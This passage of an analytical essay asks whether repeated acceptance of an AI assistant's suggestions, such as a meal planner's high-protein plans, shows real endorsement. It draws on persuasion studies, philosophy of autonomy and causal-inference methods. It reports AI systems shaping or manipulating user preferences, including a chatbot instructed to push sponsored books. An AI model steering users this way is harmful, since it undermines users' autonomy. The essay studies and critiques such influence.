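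It is hard to say how much of this counts as manufacture, since people are supposed to change their minds when they learn new facts. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's views change after a conversation with an AI to how they change in deliberative polls, in which ordinary citizens discuss a policy with balanced information. An AI that moves people in the same direction as balanced discussion is more plausibly informing them. This comparison works for public policy, where such polls exist, but not for personal preferences such as what to eat for dinner, where they don't.

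### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

In all of these experiments, the assistant may have changed what people wanted or believed. A system can also change how people express a preference without changing the preference itself. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. A system that learns from human comparisons has to assume some rule by which people turn what they value into a choice. Researchers usually look for the rule that best fits how people choose, but this group tried to get people to choose according to the rule the system assumes.

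Participants learned a simple game in which a delivery van loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. Suppose the van starts ten moves from its destination, so driving straight there is worth 50 − 10 = 40 points. Route A collects three coins in five moves but ends up fifteen moves away. Route B collects nothing in five moves and ends up five moves away.

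One rule adds up the points within each route. Route A scores 3 − 5 = −2 and route B scores −5, so people should prefer A. Another rule, called regret, measures how far a route falls short of the best possible total, which is 40. After route A the van can still earn 50 − 15 = 35, for a total of 33 and a regret of 7. After route B the van can still reach a total of 40, so the regret is zero and people should prefer B. A learner that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret every such choice.

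| What the researchers changed | People per group | Answers moved towards total points | Answers moved towards low regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each route's score under the rule | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the rule | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained them in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

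The rewording was slight. The neutral question asked which path people preferred, and the others asked which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. In a version of the game with random tunnels, new wordings had no significant effect in the intended direction, and one moved answers significantly towards a different rule from the one intended. The groups were tiny, so the intended effects may just have been too small to detect.

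Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as a way to get better data. Systems using the adjusted answers usually learned to play the game well more reliably, though not when people had trained on total points and then compared routes in the same game. The researchers could check this because they had set the scoring themselves, but choices about dinners or careers have no scoring to check against. If an assistant's wording led users to answer in line with its model, the model would predict them better, and a company could easily mistake that for a better understanding of what they want. The experiments also couldn't test whether people who learn to answer a certain way eventually come to want things that way, because the game's rules fixed what was worth wanting.

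### The experiment that is still missing

Testing the meal planner's case requires a more specific experiment, in which one assistant makes the same suggestion to the same person in separate conversations and researchers then measure the person's preference. There seem to be few such tests, if any. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that research has concentrated on manipulation visible within a single session, while persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect.

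*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) has the closest design. It collects conversations between 770 Italian adults and one of four language models. Each person discussed the same topic (climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation) with the same model once a week for four weeks, and reported after each session how far their opinion had changed. The sessions were weekly, like the meal planner's, but their content was almost the opposite. The AI had instructions to point out fallacies in the user's first message, and cards on the screen encouraged users to argue back. There was no comparison group without an AI, and only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered finished all four weeks. The data could show how opinions develop over several conversations, but not what happens when an assistant keeps proposing the same thing to someone who sees no reason to object.

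Other experiments have tested repetition but not its effect on preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. This is good evidence that repeated exposure to one biased source can shift people's judgements, but judging whether a face looks sad is different from having a preference, and the experiment lasted only one session. The text-message experiment on trivia repeated the same statements over 15 days, but it measured only belief.

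Simulated users are cheaper than real ones and never drop out. But in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, the effects of repetition depended on which language model played the users, so a simulation can't establish how people would respond.

Real conversations also differ from simple repetition because the assistant changes too. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports that both people and language models shifted their positions during long debates, and that shifts became rare as the debates went on, especially from the 21st turn. A user who objects to protein suggestions in week two may get pasta in week three. The assistant is most likely to repeat a suggestion to users who never object, and their silence makes their preferences hard to read.

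The evidence is better on how long the effect of a single conversation lasts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes a follow-up with 2,782 people, 5 to 10 months after an AI had tried to change their minds. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. If weekly suggestions work like this, the effect of each would mostly fade, and the user would drift back once the suggestions stopped. But each weekly suggestion arrives long before the effect of the last one has worn off, and the user also acts on it by cooking and eating the meal. No existing study can show whether the fifth plan adds to the effect of the first four or only keeps it from fading.

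## Why consistency that a system produced is weak evidence of endorsement

Until someone runs that experiment, anyone who reads "prefers high-protein meals" in the meal planner's profile has to judge how strongly a run of five acceptances supports the hypothesis that the meal planner would endorse the preference on reflection. A likelihood ratio makes this judgement exact. It is how many times more probable the five acceptances are if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

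### Five choices with and without a prompt

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the user endorses the preference. Suppose also that, when nobody prompts them, people who endorse high-protein dinners choose one 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses one 40% of the time, perhaps because there is chicken in the fridge. A single choice is then twice as probable from an endorser, so it raises the analyst's confidence from 50% to 67%. If the choices are independent, each further one doubles the odds again:

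(0.8 / 0.4)⁵ = 2⁵ = 32

About 33% of people who endorse the plan would choose it five times in a row, but only about 1% of other people would. If the two groups are equally common, the odds that someone who does this endorses the plan are about 32 to 1, or 97% confidence. This is why it is usually sensible to trust a steady choice.

Now suppose the assistant opens every Sunday with a high-protein plan. Endorsers accept it 95% of the time, and other people, who have no particular reason to object, accept it 85% of the time:

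(0.95 / 0.85)⁵ ≈ 1.74

Now 77% of endorsers and 44% of everyone else would produce an unbroken run, so the analyst's confidence rises only to 64%. The user would have to accept 32 plans in a row, over more than seven months, to provide as much evidence as five unprompted choices.

These rates are invented, but a busy person could plausibly produce them. Suppose that on three Sundays out of four the user takes whatever the assistant proposes, and on the other one they think about dinner and choose as they would have unprompted. Endorsers then accept 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 95% of the time, and others accept 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 85%. The two groups differ only on the Sundays when they think about dinner. If the analyst knew which Sundays those were, each acceptance on one of them would still double the odds that the user is an endorser, but the analyst can't tell from a reply like "great, send me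 the shopping list" whether the user thought about it.

The analyst can also limit how much weight acceptances carry without knowing how often endorsers accept. If people who don't endorse the plan accept it with probability q, one acceptance can't multiply the odds of endorsement by more than 1/q, even if endorsers never refuse. With q at 85%, five acceptances multiply the odds by at most 2.25, which would raise an initial estimate of 50% to 69%. The user in the framing example mildly disliked high-protein plans and still accepted 98% of them because of the assistant's wording. If everyone who doesn't endorse the plans behaved like that, five acceptances could raise the estimate from 50% to about 53% at most.

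Many profiles don't record whether the assistant prompted a choice. Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the assistant prompted all five choices or none of them. Averaged over the two cases, the probability of five acceptances is 55% if the user endorses the preference and 23% if not, so the analyst ends up 71% confident that the user endorses it. Five acceptances should also raise the analyst's estimate of the probability that the assistant was prompting the user from 50% to 78%, because few people choose the same kind of dinner five times in a row without prompting.

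### Several copies of one newspaper

Multiplying the ratio by itself five times assumes that each Sunday is an independent test of what the user thinks. In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone who checks a doubtful memory of a train time against a timetable that exists only in their memory. He compares this to buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. Any error in one copy would appear in the others. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* describes justification as appealing to something independent.

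Suppose a user thinks carefully about dinner in week one, chooses a high-protein plan unprompted, and repeats the choice for four weeks out of habit. The repeats come from the first choice, so all five together are only as much evidence as the first. The likelihood ratio is 2 and the confidence is 67%, not the 97% that five independent choices would give. If the user's first choice was to accept a prompted suggestion, the ratio is 1.12 and the confidence is 53%, no matter how many weeks the user repeats it.

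Most people probably fall somewhere between complete independence and pure habit. If someone reconsiders dinner one week in four and otherwise repeats last week's choice, five unprompted choices give a ratio of about 3.1 and a confidence of 76%. This problem arises without AI, but an assistant can add a second source of copying. If it suggests protein in week five because it stored that the user accepted it in week one, both the suggestion and the answer may be repeats. An analyst who counts them separately makes the same mistake as a user who treats an assistant's five identical remarks about protein as five findings.

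The comparison with newspapers slightly understates the evidence from the meal planner. A second copy of the paper contains nothing new, but the user has eaten the dinners since the last acceptance and might have found them dull. Later acceptances are therefore some evidence that the dinners were at least tolerable. The strength of that evidence depends on whether a bored user would say so on a Sunday evening.

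### Why a refusal is worth more than an acceptance

In the prompted case, endorsers refuse 5% of the time and other people refuse 15% of the time. A refusal is a third as probable from an endorser, so a single one lowers the analyst's estimate that the person is an endorser from 50% to 25%. Starting from the same 50%, four acceptances and one refusal give 34%. It takes about ten acceptances to offset one refusal.

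Without prompting, the corresponding rates are 20% and 60%, which also gives a ratio of one third. So prompting makes acceptances weaker evidence but leaves refusals just as informative, because a user in this example refuses only on Sundays when they have thought about dinner. Refusals become rare, however. Someone who doesn't endorse the plans refuses about once in seven weeks, so an analyst who looks after five weeks may find none.

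A method that looks for what is stable across many reactions, as UPSHIFT does, could treat a single refusal among twenty acceptances as noise, even though it may be the only one the user thought about. But a refusal can also have a temporary cause, such as the user having eaten chicken at lunch. The 5% rate for endorsers allows for that, but a real system would have to estimate that rate.

### When consistency counts for nothing

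Consistency that a system helped to produce can still be evidence of endorsement, except in a special case. The table gives the analyst's confidence after five independent acceptances, always starting from 50%.

| Effect of the suggestion | Endorsers accept | Others accept | Ratio after five | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 80% | 40% | 32 | 97% |
| Moves nearly everyone | 95% | 85% | 1.74 | 64% |
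| Makes both groups equally consistent | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% |
| Helps only endorsers to follow through | 95% | 40% | 76 | 99% |
| Makes others more compliant than endorsers | 85% | 95% | 0.57 | 36% |

When prompting makes users who endorse a preference and users who don't equally consistent, the likelihood ratio is 1, so the acceptances should not change the analyst's confidence. An analyst who had good reason to be 90% confident before the first suggestion, perhaps because the user had once described a training plan, should still be 90% confident. Replacing "prefers high-protein meals" with "doesn't really like protein" would be as much of a mistake as treating the five acceptances as evidence of the preference.

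Consistent choices prompted by a system are evidence against endorsement only if people who endorse those choices accept its suggestions less often than other people do. This could happen if, for example, people who care about what they eat swap the suggested chicken for tofu while people with no opinion accept it, but it would take data to show that this happens.

Some suggestions make a record of someone's choices better evidence of what they endorse. A reminder to go for a walk at noon may work only on people who already wanted to walk more, because everyone else dismisses it. Five walks after such reminders would then be stronger evidence of endorsement than five spontaneous ones, since fewer people who endorse walking would have forgotten to go. Prompting weakens the evidence when it leads people to make choices they don't endorse.

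### Whether the origin matters if the person approves

So far the question has been what an observer can infer from a record. But if the user thinks it over and concludes that they are glad to eat this way, someone could reasonably say that it no longer matters whether an assistant started the habit.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this position its best-known foundation in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* that a first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. The meal planner may be close to a wanton about dinner, with no view about which desires should win. Having no such view is probably the most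 common reason for not endorsing a preference.

Frankfurt's example of a willing drug addict separates approval from behaviour. The man's addiction is so strong that he will take the drug whatever he thinks of it, but he is also glad to want it. An unwilling addict takes the drug just as reliably and hates doing so. Counting doses would therefore give an observer no evidence about which man approves (a likelihood ratio of 1). For Frankfurt, the two men differ in their present attitudes, and the example does not depend on how either became addicted.

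Frankfurt later made the point explicit. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes him as holding that if someone is wholeheartedly behind a desire, and it fits reasonably well with the rest of their psychology, then "it really does not matter how he got that way" for moral responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frankfurt also came to describe approval as "satisfaction", an absence of restlessness or resistance towards one's motives. The meal planner case easily meets that standard, because someone who accepts dinner plans without thinking feels no restlessness about them.

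Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that where a person's values came from doesn't affect whether she can be blamed for acting on them. He uses a hard case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, in which covert manipulation turns a woman named Beth into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If Beth then maliciously injures someone, Talbert says, the victim can reasonably blame her, because blame responds to the ill will that a person's actions show. The victim doesn't need to know who gave Beth her values to see how little weight she gives to another person's safety.

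This is persuasive about blame, which concerns what other people may reasonably feel towards Beth, but not about what her manipulators may conclude. Even if Beth is to blame for the attack, the people who altered her could hardly cite her enthusiasm as evidence that the change suited her. An assistant that infers approval from the responses of a user it has been steering for months is in the manipulators' position, though its influence is far milder.

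### Accounts in which history matters

Mogensen notes in *Once More Without Feeling* that several philosophers think a person's present state of mind doesn't settle whether they are autonomous, because their past must also be free of certain kinds of manipulation. Mele has defended such a view since his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995). His main argument uses cases in which someone's values are reversed overnight. In one, a woman has become exceptionally kind through years of effort. While she sleeps, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her consent, and the next morning she acts on them. Many people feel that she isn't responsible, although she approves of what she does as fully as any real killer might.

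Mele states this as a precise condition. People are not responsible for an action if they were responsible for having long-standing values that ruled out even wanting to do it, recent manipulation without their consent suddenly and radically changed those values, and the new values leave them no real alternative. He also describes Phil, a generous man who believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame. Surgeons implant the opposite belief overnight, and on Saturday Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does. Few people would deny Phil credit for this, even though part of his outlook was implanted. An artificial origin is therefore not enough to disqualify an attitude.

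The person planning meals falls well short of meeting Mele's condition. They had no settled values against protein, the change took weeks, and they can still ask for pasta. The case of Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist, fits better because the recommender reversed a strong dislike in one step. But Mele's condition describes one way of losing responsibility, so a preference that falls outside it may still not be the person's own in every sense that matters.

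John Christman's account in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) suits gradual influence better. It considers how a desire developed and sets three conditions for autonomy, which Mele (1993) quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when attending to it, or would not have resisted if they had attended to it. Second, nothing that inhibits self-reflection caused this lack of resistance. Third, the self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

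On Christman's account, a preference's origin matters because of what the person would think of that origin. Suppose a user planning meals learned that the assistant first suggested protein because it was a popular default, and kept suggesting it because they had said yes. Many people would not mind, and the preference would then be theirs. If it turned out that a supplement company had paid for the default, the same person might well have resisted, and the preference would not be theirs even though the dinners were identical.

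Christman's test requires minimal rationality, which rules out obvious contradictions among a person's beliefs. A user would fail it if they thought that protein dinners keep them full but also knew that they raid the fridge every night after eating one. The test otherwise puts few limits on what a person can want. Christman allows that someone could autonomously want their choices formed in a way that most people would find objectionable. A person who decides, after some thought, to let an assistant choose all their dinners for a year could therefore have preferences of their own at the end of it.

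For Alice and her soothing diet assistant, the test seems to give a different answer from Kanwal and Tran's version of reflective endorsement. She approves in the end, but she would presumably have resisted the process if she had noticed it happening. The two philosophical approaches disagree about which of her preferences should have authority, the question Carroll and colleagues ask.

### Whether approval can itself be manufactured

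A defender of Frankfurt can reply that a desire belongs to a person if it fits their other desires and values. Christman answers that conditioning can produce a coherent, integrated set of desires as easily as a single one, and can keep someone developing for life along the lines their brainwashers chose. He also rejects the remedy of telling people where a desire came from and seeing whether they still identify with it, because severe enough conditioning may have shaped that reaction too.

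Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, discusses a less extreme case from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman. A woman grows up learning that she ought to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she disapproves of herself for not wanting to. On a simple hierarchical account, her disapproval has authority and should override her reluctance. Most people have the opposite intuition, because her upbringing produced the disapproval, while the reluctance seems to be really her own.

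An assistant could slightly change the standards by which a user judges their own desires. Suppose it praises someone's discipline every week as they plan their meals, and they come to want to be a disciplined eater while still craving pasta. Asked whether they approve of their taste for protein, they would say yes. The experiments on false feedback suggest that such changes are possible for political opinions, but they don't show how far someone's standards for judging their own desires can move.

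The arithmetic for acceptances also applies to statements of approval. Suppose that 90% of people who would endorse the preference on independent reflection say "yes, I'm happy with it" when asked, as do 30% of everyone else. One such answer raises an analyst's estimate of the probability that the person is in the first group from 50% to 75%. If months of praise from the assistant raise the 30% to 75%, the same answer raises the estimate only to 55%, because the praise can produce approval without endorsement.

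Frankfurt could object that "independent reflection" assumes what it needs to prove. Every standpoint from which a person judges their desires has causes, so the search for an uninfluenced standpoint would never end. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants approval free of all influence. But the evidential argument requires only that the approval not come from the same source whose effect it is supposed to vindicate. A view formed through friends, books and a few cooked meals would meet that requirement, even though these are influences too.

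### Sour grapes and hidden influence

Limited options can also change what people want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes, decides they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster calls this adaptive preference formation and thinks it undermines autonomy. He does not object in this way to character planning, in which someone knows what is out of reach and deliberately trains themselves to want what they can have.

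Adaptive preference formation and character planning can end in the same contentment, and Colburn argues that Elster never found a principled way to separate them. The fact that adaptation is unconscious doesn't separate them, because people also become hungry or sleepy without deciding to, and nobody thinks that threatens their autonomy. The fact that higher-order preferences guide character planning doesn't either, since an obedient wife's higher-order preference may itself be an adaptation to a society that gives independent women few options.

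On Colburn's own account, people decide for themselves what is valuable if they endorse it and their reflection is independent. Endorsement is a disposition, so a scientist who chose cancer research over a career as a pianist can endorse that choice without ever having weighed the two. This fits the meal planner, who may never have thought about protein but would have some view if they did. Reflection is independent only if it is free of covert influence, which Colburn defines as influence that explains a preference only while the person doesn't know about it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour because I can't reach them" and keep finding them sour for that reason.

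Another of Colburn's examples is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. Audience members who learn about this may still want ice cream, but they will then either have another reason for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the trick will no longer explain a sincere preference.

Repeated exposure does better on this test than one might expect. People can say "I like lentils because I've eaten them every week since March" without undermining the preference. Convenience isn't covert either, since people who order their usual meal because it's easy would admit it. Repeated claims do worse. Accepting the explanation "I believe that protein keeps me full because my assistant has mentioned it five times" undermines the belief, unless the person thinks the assistant checked the research each time.

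A user whose meal planner only shows high-protein plans may lose interest in risotto because it never comes up, much as the fox lost interest in the grapes he couldn't reach. But the user can get risotto by asking for it. The comparison is closer for people who rely on a feed and have no easy way to ask for what it leaves out.

Much of the consistency that a system produces therefore passes Colburn's test for autonomy, but it is still poor evidence of endorsement. A user who says yes because it is Sunday is under no hidden influence, yet we can learn very little from their five acceptances about what they think of protein.

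### Reasons and other causes

Parents, friends, cookbooks and the price of chicken all shape what people like to eat, and Christman accepts from the start that nobody is self-made. If having an outside cause discredited a preference, every preference would be discredited. An argument therefore fails if it rests only on the fact that an AI system was among a preference's causes.

A better argument distinguishes between kinds of cause. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Colburn quotes, separates influences that subvert people's reflective and critical faculties from those that improve them. One practical test is whether the influence would have worked even without good reasons for the preference. A friend who persuades someone to try lentils by cooking a good stew gives them a reason, since a bad stew would have failed. But if the assistant's popular default had been risotto, and the same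 user's profile would now read "prefers risotto", then the record reflects the choice of default rather than the merits of protein.

Real influences are usually mixed. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, people who talked to a human listener rated the support no higher than they had expected, so the quality of the conversation mattered. Even the effect of mere exposure depends partly on merit, since repeated sniffing didn't make people like the smell of cheese or faeces any more. An apparent reason can also persuade mainly through repetition. "Protein keeps people full" is an argument the first time someone hears it, but by the fifth time, most of its effect may come from familiarity.

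An influence that gives good reasons affects people for whom those reasons hold more than people for whom they don't, like the reminder that gets only willing walkers out of the door. The two groups then choose differently, so their choices remain informative. An influence that works regardless of reasons pushes everyone in the same direction, which moves the likelihood ratio toward one. A very good argument might also get nearly everyone to accept, but it would do so by turning people who didn't endorse the choice into people who do. The analyst should then raise the starting odds of endorsement, even though each acceptance would still be weak evidence.

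Influence that bypasses reasons is not always wrong. Kanwal and Tran point to Aristotle's view that moral education shapes desire through habit, and to public health campaigns that try to change what smokers want. Parents who serve broccoli every week rely on repetition more than argument, and few people mind. Their child may well grow up to be glad of it. But the parents couldn't prove that the child endorses eating broccoli by counting how often the child ate it at their table.

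### Governing how preferences develop

If a system will influence its users whatever it does, matching their current preferences is too weak a goal. Kanwal and Tran argue that a system judged only by whether it satisfies expressed preferences could score well either by respecting people or by shaping what they want, and we couldn't tell which from the score. The same problem arises with equal acceptance rates. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, is to govern how preferences change over time. They treat preferences as having layers, from passing wants through practical goals and a sense of identity to lasting values, and they place five constraints on a system that tries to improve someone's well-being.

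Reflective endorsement is one of these constraints, and Alice's case shows the problem with it. Kanwal and Tran accept that the result depends on when one asks, and mention asking over a longer period as an alternative. A constraint of inner coherence limits conflict between layers, such as when someone takes a job to support their family and the job then keeps them away from their family. Neither constraint would detect a system that had reshaped every layer together, which is Christman's objection to integration.

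The constraint on influence does better here because it doesn't rely on the person's approval. It compares the person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

Δ(t) = d( E[θₜ | system], E[θₜ | baseline] )

Here θₜ is the person's preference state at time t, E is the average over possible outcomes, and d measures the distance between two states. The sum of Δ over the whole period must stay below a budget B, and Δ must never exceed a maximum δ. The baseline might be minimal intervention for a shopping app, or a human teacher for a tutoring system.

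Suppose the assistant permanently raises the meal planner's liking for protein to 5.5 out of 10, when it would otherwise have stayed at 5. The gap of 0.5 counts against the assistant every week, so it uses up a budget of 10 after 20 weeks, although the preference hasn't changed since the first. Because the formula adds up the gap over time, it penalises a small lasting change more than a large brief one. That makes sense for an unwanted habit, but it is odd for a taste the person is glad to have. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast preferences change, but their definition limits the size of the gap at any moment, so a system could open up the whole permitted gap in a week.

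Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that the baseline also has a weakness. A comparison with no intervention protects whatever the person would have wanted anyway, including an addiction or a prejudice. In such cases, intervention may restore the person's agency.

Epistemic integrity requires that a system not increase the factual errors on which a preference depends. This requirement would cover a false claim that protein keeps people full, and its advantage is that people can check the claim without deciding whose approval counts. It wouldn't cover a change in taste that involved no belief, and Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreements from it.

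The last constraint, empowerment under uncertainty, applies most directly to the meal planner. The less certain a system is about what someone wants, the more it should favour keeping their options open over committing to its best guess. An assistant that infers 97% confidence from five acceptances would reasonably go on planning high-protein dinners, but if it accounts for the effect of its own prompting and arrives at 64%, it should keep risotto as an option.

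Kanwal and Tran don't say how large the budgets should be, how to measure the distance between two states of preference, or who should choose the baseline. They acknowledge this, and the numbers would depend on value judgements that no formula can make. Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose past or future self to serve. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A weekly dinner suggestion may need little more than a second dish to choose from. An assistant that someone consults every day about their career or marriage could change much more, and five agreeable answers from that person would be just as hard to interpret.

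## How to test whether a preference depends on the system

To interpret five agreeable answers, a company can look up who suggested the option, correct its data for what users saw, or change what the assistant does and watch whether users' choices change too. Researchers developed most of these methods for recommender systems or medical trials, but they would also work for an assistant that plans dinners.

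### Who raised the option, and how often

The easiest method is to keep a dated log of who first mentioned an option, how often the user and the assistant each brought it up afterwards, and which alternatives the user saw. For the meal planner, the log would show that the assistant mentioned protein first and opened with it on all five Sundays. The analyst in the earlier example, who was 71% confident without a log that the user endorsed the preference, would be 64% confident with this one, or 97% if the log showed instead that the user chose protein unprompted each time.

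Memory systems keep only part of this information. *MemBubble* (2026), a benchmark on how memory affects the variety of a model's answers, marks each preference in its memory entries as explicit or inferred and includes a verbatim quote as evidence. The entries have no field for what the assistant said just before the quote, so "yes, the protein one again" would be stored without the suggestion it answered. Lu and colleagues designed a memory that stores beliefs about the user instead of content from the history. That makes an outdated preference easier to revise, but nobody can trace a belief back to the assistant's first suggestion unless the system also stores where the belief came from.

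In *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses a full conversation log to trace where decisions came from. Language models break the user's goal into small requirements, such as "include a rest stop after lunch", and link each one to the messages that introduced it or may have led to it. In 638 public conversations with AI assistants, users did 75–89% of the work of shaping goals, but the AI's share was larger for the details. In planning tasks, the AI introduced about 38% of the requirements. For example, a user might ask a meal planner for a week of dinners, and the assistant might decide that they should be high in protein.

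A log shows what came first, but not whether it caused what followed. A user who had just read an article about protein might have raised it a minute later anyway. Kim and colleagues checked samples of the tool's output by hand and found it over 90% accurate, but this only means that people read the conversations the same way the tool did, and the researchers describe the scores as estimates. When 10 people saw the analysis of their own conversations, nine noticed something about the collaboration they had missed. Their ratings of how much the AI had shaped their goals changed by an average of 1.6 points on a five-point scale, but some rose and others fell, so the average rating fell by only 0.4. Some may have anchored on the tool's numbers.

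### Holdout groups

A company can measure cause directly with a holdout group, which consists of users chosen at random who do not receive the suggestion being tested. Suppose 75% of prompted users choose the high-protein plan and 30% of the holdout group choose it unprompted. The share of prompted choosers who chose the plan because of the prompt is then

(75% − 30%) / 75% = 60%

Out of every 100 users, 30 would choose the plan with or without a prompt, 45 would choose it only when prompted, and 25 would not choose it either way. So 75 would choose it when prompted, and 45 of those 75 (60%) would not choose it otherwise.

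The 60% figure assumes that prompting puts nobody off. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) proves that the calculation gives the share caused by an exposure if researchers assign the exposure at random and it never prevents the outcome. It adds that people who use such figures rarely state these assumptions. Suppose that, in every 100 users, the prompt puts off 10 who would otherwise have chosen the plan. Then only 20 would choose it either way, so 55 of the 75 prompted choosers, or 73%, chose it because of the prompt. In the most extreme case that fits the same data, the prompt puts off 25 users and the share is 93%. The 60% is therefore a minimum. Some people probably do react against suggestions. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people moved away from the AI's stance in 19.3% of cases, although some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

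The 60% is a figure for the whole group, and the share can be very different for a particular user. Suppose half the users do weight training. Of these, 55% choose the plan when prompted and 50% when not, so the prompt caused only 9% of their prompted choices. Among the other half, the figures are 95% and 10%, so the prompt caused 89%. Across all users, the figures are still 75% and 30%, and the overall share is still 60%. It would therefore be wrong to tell a weight trainer that the assistant was probably responsible for their choice.

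Dividing users more finely helps, but it can't show for certain whether the prompt caused one person's choice. As *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out, nobody can observe both what a person did with an exposure and what the same person would have done without it. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (2014) shows that even a perfect trial gives only a range for the probability that an exposure caused one person's outcome. If the outcome is more than twice as common with the exposure as without it, that probability exceeds 50%. The ratio for the dinners is 2.5, so if we know nothing else about the meal planner, the prompt more likely than not caused any one acceptance.

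The same calculation can be done with data from a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) randomly marked a fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep. When a chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was instructed to persuade, 61.2% did. Therefore, at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book from the persuasive chatbot would have chosen an unsponsored one if the chatbot had only listed sponsored books first.

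Holdouts can fail in several ways. If the company trains one model on everybody's choices, the prompted users' acceptances change what the holdout group sees, which probably narrows the gap between the groups. Users in the holdout may also have received the suggestion for months before the test began. Attrition, which Mitchell and colleagues list among the main weaknesses of long trials, can also distort the result. If 20 of the 25 prompted users who refuse the plan delete the app, 75 of the remaining 80 choose it, and the calculation gives 68% instead of 60%. The company can avoid this by counting everyone it originally assigned to each group.

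A holdout also can't show whether anyone regrets the choice. The reminder to go for a walk could easily have caused 60% of the walks, with nearly all of those walkers glad they went.

### Reweighting what the system showed

Some companies can't or won't withhold suggestions, but still have logs of what they showed to whom. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, borrowed a correction for such logs from medical statistics and survey sampling. Inverse propensity scoring gives each observation more weight the less likely the system was to obtain it:

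estimate = 1/(U × I) × Σ δ(u,i) / P(u,i)

U is the number of users and I is the number of items. The sum covers only the pairs of user u and item i with an observed response. P(u,i) is the propensity, the probability of observing that response, and δ(u,i) is the quantity to average, such as a rating or the error in a predicted rating.

Suppose 50 of 100 users would give a risotto five stars and the other 50 would give it one star, so its true average is 3. The app shows it to 80% of the people who would love it and 10% of the people who would hate it, and collects 40 five-star ratings and 5 one-star ratings. Their plain average is about 4.6. Dividing each rating by its propensity, the probability that the app showed that user the dish, gives 40 × 5/0.8 = 250 and 5 × 1/0.1 = 50. The total of 300 divided by 100 users is 3.

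Schnabel and colleagues trained recommenders on ratings of songs or coats that people had picked for themselves, then tested them on ratings of items drawn at random. With the correction, the average squared error fell from 1.89 to 0.99 for songs and from 1.20 to 1.09 for coats.

Every propensity, meaning the probability that the system showed an item, has to be above zero. If an assistant has never suggested risotto, there are no responses to risotto to reweight. When propensities are small, a few users can swing the result, because a response to an item with a 1% chance of being shown counts a hundred times. Inaccurate propensities also bias the result. Schnabel and colleagues found that correcting with even poor estimates was better than not correcting, but the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes how to evaluate propensities in complex cases as an open problem.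 A company can avoid much of this by recording the probability with which it showed each item and by showing some items at random.

### Subtracting the loop from old ratings

Old data often come without any record of what the system recommended. Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, tried to recover people's own preferences from a single table of users' ratings. They assume that

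observed ratings = true ratings + accepted recommendations

where the recommendations themselves depend on the observed ratings and on how similar items are to each other. A loop of this kind amplifies patterns, such as a tendency for fans of one crime series to like another. The method therefore breaks the table down into separate patterns, each with a strength s, and shrinks each one to

true strength = −1/(2αs) + √(1/(4α²s²) + 1/α)

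where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the loop is. With α = 1, a pattern of strength 2 shrinks to 0.78 and a pattern of strength 0.5 shrinks to 0.41, so the strongest patterns lose the largest share.

Sinha and colleagues then scored datasets by the fraction of ratings that the recommender seemed to have affected. Two collections of joke ratings from a site without a recommender scored 4–5%. Netflix scored 27%, and three successively larger collections from the film site MovieLens scored 28%, 30% and 38%. The joke site's lower scores are reassuring. But a music experiment in which people could not see download counts scored 11%, so a score of 12% for a collection of food reviews may not mean much.

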